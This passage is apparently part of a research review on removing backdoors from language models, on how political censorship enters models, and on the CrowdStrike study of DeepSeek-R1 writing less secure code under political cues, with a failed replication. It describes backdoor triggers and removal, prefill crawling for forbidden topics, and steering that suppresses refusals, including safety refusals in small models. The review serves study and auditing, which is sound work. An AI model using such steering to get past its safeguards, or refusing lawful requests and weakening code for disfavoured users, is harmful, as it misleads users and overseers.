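They then tested whether the features that detected the trigger also controlled the behaviour. In one test, they deleted features to see whether the trigger stopped working. In the other, called steering, they added a feature to prompts without a trigger to see whether the model switched language anyway.

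The 15th layer of the 8B model had perfect or nearly perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For French, only the residual stream detectors gave useful control. In the best run, deleting a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single residual stream feature made the model write French after 89% of prompts without a trigger. Adding the best attention or MLP feature did so only about 2% of the time.

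Deletion worked even better for German, cutting the rate from 92% to zero, but adding the same kind of feature almost never produced German. The team attributes this to German making up less than 1% of the training text, so one feature may be enough to interrupt the switch but not to start it. These are the best results from many runs with different settings, so an auditor should not expect to match them.

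Features near the end of the model can mislead an auditor in another way. In the last layer, the highest-scoring French features mostly reflected a choice of language the model had already made. Deleting them did not weaken the trigger. The model produced French after 77% of prompts, compared with 71% before the deletion.

All this relied on knowing the trigger. To imitate an auditor who does not know it, the researchers trained some autoencoders on text with the trigger removed. In the 15th layer, these autoencoders contained features that could steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation had already mostly disabled both triggers, so the team could not tell whether deleting the features would also disable them. In the 26th layer, deleting the features cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German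 rate from 92% to 39%. However, the team still chose the features using prompts with the real triggers. On the 24B model, the autoencoders did not train reliably.

### Pruning neurons

Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, edits individual neurons without requiring the original trigger. It first searches for short strings that make the model's output on a harmful request resemble its output on a harmless one. These strings are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the real triggers, but they elicit harmful answers about as often as the real triggers do.

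The method then compares each neuron's average activity with and without such a string. If the difference is large, the method multiplies the neuron's weights by a small number, which nearly silences the neuron. On average, this affects about 0.1% of neurons.

Across four kinds of attack on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the mean success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9%. The models often kept more than 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Llama-2-7B was the hardest case, with 9.4% of attacks still succeeding. On the much larger Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

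The search relies on the backdoor making the model answer requests it would normally refuse, so it would miss a backdoor that instead makes the model insert a security flaw into an ordinary program.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

If different backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing a known one might also remove an unknown one. Antoun and colleagues found some evidence of shared mechanisms in Gaperon. In the 8B model, some features responded to both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare, but they found no shared features in the 1B model.

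In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They inserted up to eight backdoors into each model. When triggered, a backdoor made the model switch language, take a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or print a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on about 200 texts in which the original text continued unchanged after the trigger, mixed with about 100 times as many ordinary texts.

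In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained after others were removed. Training on ordinary text alone removed none of the backdoors, so general forgetting doesn't explain the suppression.

Bouger and colleagues then compared how unlearning different backdoors changed the models' activations. Unlearning one backdoor tended to remove a second when it changed the activations in much the same way as unlearning the second directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this similarity and removal of the second backdoor was about 0.9. But a defender can't use the similarity to predict success against an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

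All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd words in the middle of a text. In a small test of this, the team replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

### Planting a dummy backdoor

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can weaken the backdoor by planting a second one and training it away. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned models on 200 examples that paired a dummy trigger with harmful answers, then on 200 more that paired the same trigger with refusals. This also removed nearly all of the unknown backdoor's effect, whether its trigger was a random string, a writing style or a sentence structure.

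The approach depends on the two backdoors having the same aim. Iwahana and colleagues found that triggers for harmful answers changed the model's activations in similar directions from the middle layers onward, even when one trigger was a string and the other a style. Some of this similarity may come from the similar answers rather than from a shared mechanism. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful answers. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted or plant several dummy backdoors.

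Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim that their method needs no such guess. It trains the model on harmless science questions, then makes it unlearn them by pushing its internal representation of those questions in the opposite direction. They report attack success rates below 1% afterwards, compared with 13% to 27% after an older method that plants and removes known triggers.

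If this holds up, the dummy need not resemble the attack at all, which is hard to reconcile with Iwahana's failed test. But the evidence is weaker. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for two of its three models. BackFlush also trains on ordinary question-and-answer data throughout, and the comparison has no run with that data alone, so it isn't clear how much the science questions contribute.

| Method | Models | Success rate before | Success rate after | Change in capability | Origin of the backdoors |
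| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning neurons (Li) | Five models, 7–9B | 65.2% on average | 2.9% on average | Often keeps over 97% of benchmark performance | Authors' fine-tuning or weight editing |
| Unlearning a known backdoor (Bouger) | Six models, 1–8B | Near 100% for French in Llama-3.1-8B | From near zero to almost unchanged, depending on the backdoor unlearned | Under one point on a knowledge test in the 8B models | Authors' continued pretraining, except two in Gaperon |
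| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana) | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 75–93% | 1–7% | Between −0.13 and +0.21 on a ten-point scale | Authors' fine-tuning |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana) | Mistral-7B | 55–87% | 0–1% | Loss of 0.44 to 0.59 on the same scale | Authors' fine-tuning |
| BackFlush (Rachapudi) | Three models, listed as 7–8B | 93–99% | Under 1% | Perplexity rises by 11–25% | Authors' fine-tuning |

The dummy-backdoor figures apply to a defender who receives a finished model. Each success rate comes from only 99 prompts, so 1% is a single harmful answer. Mistral lost about a tenth of its original score, more than Iwahana and colleagues' description of "no substantial degradation" suggests.

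The small loss from unlearning also doesn't include the loss from planting the known backdoors. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 while they were being planted. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra training on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who plants backdoors this way would still have to accept it.

The results for dummy backdoors and BackFlush come only from backdoors that researchers inserted by fine-tuning, and the pruning results come from backdoors inserted by fine-tuning and by direct weight editing. Only Bouger and colleagues tested removal on backdoors from a model's original pretraining, using Gaperon's French and German triggers. Unlearning either one removed the other, but the two are very similar, with the same kind of trigger and the same kind of behaviour. More encouragingly, unlearning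 the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added later, weakened both.

A capable attacker could prepare for these defences. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against attackers who know about it. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked. Someone who downloads a suspect model can apply the same treatments, but without the trigger they can't check whether the model had a backdoor or whether the treatment removed it.

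## How does political censorship enter a model, and how is it measured?

Political censorship is easier to test for than a planted backdoor, because most of the sensitive topics are well known. Finding out how a refusal or a slanted answer got into the model is difficult.

| Point of entry | What happens | Does the developer intend it? | Likely sign in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source text | A government controls what people publish, and developers collect the result | Usually not | Answers that favour the government, mostly in its own language |
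| Corpus filtering | The developer leaves out certain sources or topics | Yes, though perhaps not all the effects | Gaps in what the model knows |
| Post-training | The developer teaches refusals or approved answers | Yes | Refusals, evasions and stock phrases |

These signs overlap, and so do their causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer's home region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation policy all at once, which makes the three hard for outsiders to separate.

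Some providers also censor outside the model, using software that blocks prompts or answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that this software affects only the provider's own service, while restrictions in the weights are in every copy. A test of a company's chatbot can therefore overstate how censored the downloadable weights are.

### What Chinese rules require

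China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and to uphold "core socialist values". The rules apply to both training data and post-training. Providers must use lawful sources of data, and if a service produces banned content, they must stop generating it and correct the model, for instance by training it further.

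The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to weights published for download. But if a developer uses the same model for both, the published weights will contain any restrictions the developer trained into the model.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, turned these duties into numerical tests. A developer must assess each source before collecting data from it, and should not collect from the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The banned categories include political material, pornography and violence. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, was developed from this document, and a companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers pretraining and fine-tuning data.

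The test applies to whole sources, so it can remove much more than the banned material. If 6,000 of a foreign newspaper's 100,000 online articles fail, the developer also loses the other 94,000, including articles on sport and weather. A source with a 4% failure rate passes, but the developer must still filter what it collects.

The 2024 document also requires tests of the finished model. The developer needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. This second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national image, so the model has to give acceptable answers to many political questions rather than refuse them all.

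The two limits resemble a backdoor's attack success rate and false trigger rate, since a model does well on either pair only if it sharply separates the inputs that should trigger the behavior from those that should not. Unlike a backdoor attacker, the Chinese government publishes its requirement.

### Tracing state media into training data

The best evidence on source text comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* article of six linked studies. They began with two collections of Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

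The team compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from web crawls. They counted the five-word sequences in each document and measured the overlap with cosine similarity:

$$
\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}
$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times sequence $i$ occurs in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The team counted a score of 0.2 or above as a match. For two documents of equal length without repetition, a score of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences, which would rarely happen unless text was copied from one to the other or from a third document to both.

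About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked the known government and news domains would still collect most of this text.

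Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not public, so the researchers tested the models themselves. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated news, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether the models produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of CulturaX in general. This is good evidence that the models' training data included the state-coordinated news, though it can't show how much.

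### What the added text does to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese. They made separate versions with three kinds of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted news by topic and date
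- random Chinese documents from CulturaX, without the other two kinds

Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English. The team asked 144 questions about China and recorded how often a version's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

With 6,400 scripted articles, the rate was almost 80% for questions in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised it, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country, while the version trained on random web text still called it autocratic.

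Scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted news articles about the same events, so the effect seems to come partly from the state's wording or framing, rather than from Chinese political text in general. The rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not how much more favourable it was.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese falls in the same order.

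These 6,400 articles were in a language the model handled poorly, and it was trained on them in a concentrated block after the main pretraining. The same articles might have much less effect in a corpus with billions of words of other Chinese text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, although they got similar results when they repeated it with Llama 3.1.

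### The same question in two languages

If a model draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should have more influence on those answers than on English ones. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which prompt each answer came from, chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

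Larger models showed a bigger difference. With another language model as the judge, the figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The same pattern appeared with real questions from chatbot users and Chinese question-and-answer sites. American companies make all these models, so a buyer who avoids Chinese models is still exposed to this influence.

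The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a language. It used about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. Answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power than the English answers where the press was less free, but about the same or slightly more critical where it was freest. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern in a later audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries.

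This comparison is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Simple patriotism is a poor explanation, though, because it should also make answers in Danish or Finnish more favourable, and it doesn't. Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic models, so each judge may share the slant it was supposed to detect. The human ratings avoid this problem, but they cover only China and GPT-3.5.

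Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning but think the influence so far has probably been unintentional. Chinese editors wrote those articles for Chinese readers. If a government began publishing text to change models, that would be poisoning in the ordinary sense, and the text might look exactly the same.

### Slant without state control

A model's political slant doesn't prove that a government shaped its data, because training data can be slanted without censorship. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the mostly English training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Every dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The data's stance on eight policy issues correlated strongly with the models' stance, at 0.88, and in most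 models the correlation was already present before post-training.

An uneven supply of Chinese text may have a similar effect. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty worse in Chinese than in English. Its authors suspect the cause is training data with more text from China than from Taiwan. China has about 60 times as many people and controls the main Chinese-language platforms, and Taiwan's strict copyright law keeps some Taiwanese text out of training sets. The authors did not test this explanation by changing the data.

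Developers can try to correct such an imbalance by filtering the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its corpus. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so unfiltered Russian web text would give the model a one-sided picture of subjects such as the war in Ukraine. This is also political curation, and people will disagree about where it should stop, but the developers state what they removed and why, so others can judge the choice. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a public dataset of 118 million state media articles, may make comparable work on other countries easier.

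### Measuring refusals

Refusals are easier to count than slanted answers, but researchers disagree about which refusals count as censorship. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use "censorship" only for restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. Liu and colleagues cite Pan and Xu's main finding that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions much more often than models from elsewhere, especially on subjects sensitive in China.

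The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, measured slant as well. In its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. CAISI is hardly neutral between American and Chinese companies, and the ratio does not show how common such answers were.

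Liu and colleagues asked whether the refusals follow a political pattern or simply reflect cautious models. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones, and two small open-weight models. Their first test compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful requests that had nothing to do with politics. The quantity of interest is

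$$
D=(r^{\text{CN}}_{\text{pol}}-r^{\text{CN}}_{\text{other}})-(r^{\text{US}}_{\text{pol}}-r^{\text{US}}_{\text{other}}),
$$

where each $r$ is a refusal rate. A positive $D$ means that the gap between Chinese and American models is wider for political requests than for other ones.

They found a $D$ of 18.4 percentage points, but with only eight models, this could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, about 17 give a difference at least as large ($p=0.243$). When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, $D$ fell to −0.9. So this test offers only limited support for the idea that Chinese models, as a group, are unusually prone to refuse political requests.

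Their second test is much more convincing, because it compares each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Some requests involved organising other people, for instance through a petition, and others only expressing an opinion. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models explicitly refused.

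| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Opinion only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it refused and pointed the user to official channels, a difference that general caution can't explain.

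The refusals also depended on whether the user wanted to organise people. Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise support *for* the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship similarly found that censors targeted collective action more than criticism. But the models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, even though three of the four could correctly classify nearly all of them as posing little risk of mobilisation.

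American models showed both patterns more weakly. The experiment can't establish why, or whether Chinese regulation caused the Chinese models' results. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's own content filter as refusals, so the refusal counts combine filtering with refusals by the model itself.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points in English to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded the question without refusing. They gave heavily qualified help or redirected the user in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its English size. The Chinese results are preliminary because the researchers have not yet resolved the cases where their two AI graders disagreed.

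### Western models refuse political questions too

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, found that American models also refuse politically sensitive prompts. They built 3,600 prompts from censored tweets and from a list of questions sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of the prompts. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B refused 39%, GPT-4o 37%, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs 26%.

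Some of the tweets had broken the platform's rules, so a model could reasonably refuse such prompts for safety reasons. To separate safety refusals from censorship, the team reduced each prompt to its topic and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. They counted any refusal of this harmless question as censorship, and Llama 3.1 8B again had the highest rate, at 26.7%.

That figure is misleading because it leaves out answers the team classed as failures, such as irrelevant or nonsensical text, which made up 87% of the total for Llama 3.1 8B. Outright refusals were only 3.5% of all its answers, compared with 11.8% for the DeepSeek version. A further experiment gives better evidence that Llama's refusals depend partly on politics. When the researchers erased the concept of politics from the model's internal activity, refusals of the original prompts dropped from 63% to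 15%, although this kind of interference can also damage a model in other ways.

Under Pan and Xu's definition, Llama's refusals are not censorship, because no government required them. This distinction matters for explaining the refusals, though it may matter little to someone who needs an answer. A broad safety rule and a government's list of banned subjects can produce the same refusal. Liu and colleagues varied the country in otherwise identical requests, which distinguishes the two causes better than a total refusal rate does.

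### Crawling for forbidden topics

All these tests start from topics that the researchers already considered sensitive. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to get the list of refused topics from the model itself. Its crawler supplies the opening words of the model's response, so that the model continues with a list of topics it would normally avoid. The crawler then removes duplicates, checks which topics the model refuses, and uses the results to search for more.

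The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose public training data gave them a list of 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse. The crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts. For most models no such list exists, so a crawl can show that a topic is forbidden but not that every forbidden topic has been found.

They then examined a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its refusals were consistent with it having been trained to censor. On some subjects it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave answers in line with the Chinese government's position, which suggests it had memorised approved answers.

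Perplexity, an American AI search company, had released a version of the same model that it had trained further to remove the censorship. That version answered freely at full precision. But when the researchers tested a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, some of the refusals came back. The extra training had evidently hidden part of the censorship without removing it. Many people run quantised copies because these work on cheaper hardware, so an auditor should test the exact file that will be used.

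### Is the knowledge suppressed or absent?

A model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. If it learned to refuse during post-training, the facts may still be in its weights, but if the developer filtered every account of an event out of the corpus, there may be nothing to recover. Refusal steering can help tell these cases apart.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, worked with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. They first sorted prompts by whether the model refused them, using another language model as the judge. For each layer $\ell$, they compared the average activations just before an answer. In its simplest form, the calculation is

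$$
v_\ell=\frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{refuse}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{answer}}}{\lVert\mu_\ell^{\text{refuse}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{answer}}\rVert},
\qquad
h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha s_\ell v_\ell .
$$

The vector $v_\ell$ points from the average answer towards the average refusal. While the model writes, the method adds a multiple of this vector to its activations $h_\ell$, without changing its weights. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from refusing, and $s_\ell$ adjusts the push to the scale of each layer. The best-performing version also gives clear refusals more influence than doubtful ones and downweights directions in which ordinary answers vary a lot.

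On an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering reduced the refusal rate on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics from 92% to 24%. The model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests in a separate safety test. Its scores on mathematics and general instructions hardly changed, but its score on engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%. The researchers did not test whether steering changes the side effects of censorship, such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike reported when prompts contained political cues.

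The 92% is not comparable with Liu's refusal rates because García-Ferrero and colleagues also counted evasions, omissions and answers that followed the government line, while Liu's main figures include only explicit refusals.

Smaller models were harder to steer safely. In two 4-billion-parameter models, political refusals fell to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 55% in one and from 98% to 78% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent political and safety refusals in much the same way, so steering against one also weakens the other.

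Steering can test what a model knows because it adds the same vectors whatever the question, and those vectors can't contain the date of a particular protest or the name of a particular prisoner. If a steered model correctly gives such details when the question did not include them, it must have learned them in training, and that knowledge was suppressed before steering.

A failure to answer is harder to interpret. The model may lack the facts, but the steering may also have been too weak, or so strong that it disrupted the model. Even a fluent answer may be invented. A proper test would therefore need questions with checkable answers, and similar questions about an equally obscure but uncensored event.

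If a model correctly answers 5 of 100 questions about a banned event before steering and 70 afterwards, most of the knowledge that seemed missing was suppressed. If it gets only 8 right after steering, answers the rest confidently but wrongly, and scores 70 on an uncensored comparison event, the knowledge is more likely absent than suppressed. Even then, an auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had filtered the subject from the training data or the state had kept people from writing about it.

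García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals rather than accuracy, so they did not run such a test. However, they report that the Qwen models still contained substantial knowledge of the censored subjects, including several points of view, and conclude that it is very difficult to remove a topic completely from a huge corpus. That is plausible for famous events, which people mention in many languages and contexts, but much less certain for a local protest that only a few Chinese websites described.

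When the source text is slanted, a steered model may stop refusing but give only the official account, because steering can't supply an account that was missing from the training data. Other methods might bring out withheld answers, including activation matching, which researchers have tried on censored models, but they have the same limit. If the knowledge is absent, the user has to add it by fine-tuning the model on new text or giving it documents to consult.

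## Does censorship make a model less reliable on unrelated tasks?

Censorship would do more harm if the training that teaches a model to refuse also affected ordinary work, such as programming, whenever a prompt happened to mention a sensitive place or group. The main evidence for such a side effect comes from tests of DeepSeek-R1 in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025).

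### The CrowdStrike study

CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, the full 671-billion-parameter model, rather than DeepSeek's app or paid service, so no filter outside the model could affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as cryptography and database access. Each task came with a one-sentence instruction telling the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They added phrases to the end of this instruction that gave a customer or setting, a political cue, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these phrases was relevant to the task.

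The instruction had 121 versions, including one with nothing added. CrowdStrike sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, because a model's answers vary, collecting 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored each answer's security from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scores, one person scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, with an F1 score of 0.89.

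R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the instruction, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

The researchers tested many other models for comparison but described only a few. Two were open-weight models from unnamed Western companies, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion that reasons in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a baseline of 16% for one of these models, so R1 was competitive when the prompt had no cue. The researchers also described a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. According to CrowdStrike, it often reacted to the cues even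 more strongly than R1.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike gave R1 a prompt about Uyghurs that contained several cues and asked it for a complete web application. Every version had severe flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page and see private user data. Passwords had weak protection or none in 35% of the versions. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of each it generated, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

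The refusals are clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before refusing, R1 typically wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, often with pieces of code. Sometimes it also noted that the group was sensitive and then returned to the technical request. The final answer was still a one-sentence refusal. There was no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

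Political censorship can make a model unreliable on an unrelated task such as coding, at least in the sense that a programmer working for Falun Gong would often get no code and would know it. It is much less certain whether the code the model does write is also worse.

### How strong is the 27.2% figure?

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% relative to the rounded 19% baseline. CrowdStrike calls it an increase of almost 50%.

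Each version of the instruction produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, 47 or 48 of them were vulnerable, so the headline result rests on about 20 extra flawed answers. A standard test of whether two proportions differ by more than chance gives

$$
z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{0.231\times0.769\times\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250}\right)}}\approx 2.2,\qquad p\approx 0.03,
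$$

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. If the additions had no effect, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of comparisons. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so chance alone would produce three or four such gaps, some of them in the opposite direction. Uren suspects CrowdStrike of picking its worst results, because it published a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

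The calculation also treats the answers as independent, but five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 250 answers carry less information about coding in general than 250 separate tasks would. But both versions used the same 50 tasks, and comparing them task by task would remove the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Without the individual scores, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than $p=0.03$ indicates.

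CrowdStrike may have considerably stronger evidence than it published. Its list of 121 prompt additions matches 13 named organisations plus every combination of 12 settings and 9 political cues, counting "none" as an option in each. If the researchers built the prompts that way, each political cue appeared in 3,000 answers. With that many answers, a gap of only about two percentage points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, again assuming independence. CrowdStrike reports statistical significance for several cues, but it doesn't give the test it used or the rates for those cues.

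Another problem is that the headline example changes both the setting and the political cue. Two months earlier, the Washington Post had reported figures from CrowdStrike's tests, including the rate for industrial control systems with no political cue. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats those figures.

| End of the instruction | Vulnerable code | Reported by |
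| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | Tom's Hardware |
| Industrial control system, in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system, run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | Tom's Hardware |

If all four figures come from the same data, Tibet accounts for 4.4 points of the rise and the industrial setting for the other 3.8. The same test on 22.8% and 27.2% gives a $p$ of about 0.26, so the published numbers for Tibet are compatible with no political effect. Industrial control systems were also the riskiest type of request, according to the Post passage in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*.

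The Islamic State figure is harder to attribute to chance, but it is weak evidence about Chinese censorship because Western models also refuse to help the group. CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the count, since no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1%. R1 refused 61% of Islamic State requests, which would leave roughly 100 answers, and these may not be typical of the full set. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 10% flawed answers, and half are hard, with 40%. The overall rate of flawed answers is 25%. If the model refuses 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, the rate among the remaining answers rises to 32.5%, although the code for each task is no worse. The Falun Gong results could be distorted in the same way.

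Errors by the judge are less of a worry if they are random. If the judge correctly recognises a share $s$ of vulnerable answers and a share $c$ of secure ones, the difference it reports between two conditions is

$$
\Delta_{\text{reported}}=(s+c-1)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.
$$

With both shares at 0.91, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.2, so random errors shrink a gap but can't create one. However, a false gap could appear if the judge grades more strictly when it sees the word "Tibet". CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see the cue. Humans scored only 85 answers, fewer than one for each version of the instruction, which is far too few to reveal such a bias.

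### An attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by LessWrong user gersonkroiz, describes a failed replication on R1, carried out with Aditya Singh in the MATS research training programme. The pair ran four tests. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent cues and a control, using 20 tasks with five answers each and a judge that scored from 1 to 5. The second replaced this judge with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, such as whether an attacker could insert database commands. Neither of these two tests showed a noticeable difference between the cues and the control.

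The third test measured general programming ability, and R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompts were much more provocative. It did not refuse to work for a fictional company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". R1 refused far less often here than in CrowdStrike's test, where the refusal rate was 45%, but these prompts described a detailed engineering job, while CrowdStrike's were a single sentence.

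In the fourth test, the pair ran 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike. The benchmark uses static analysis, which checks code for known flaws without running it. They again found no noticeable difference. This test is the most useful of the four because its scoring doesn't rely on a language model.

These results weaken CrowdStrike's claim but don't refute it. The first test had only about 100 answers per condition, so even if R1's true rates were 19% and 27.2%, it would show a significant difference less than a third of the time. With 282 answers per condition, the chance would be somewhat under two in three. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator has a background in security.

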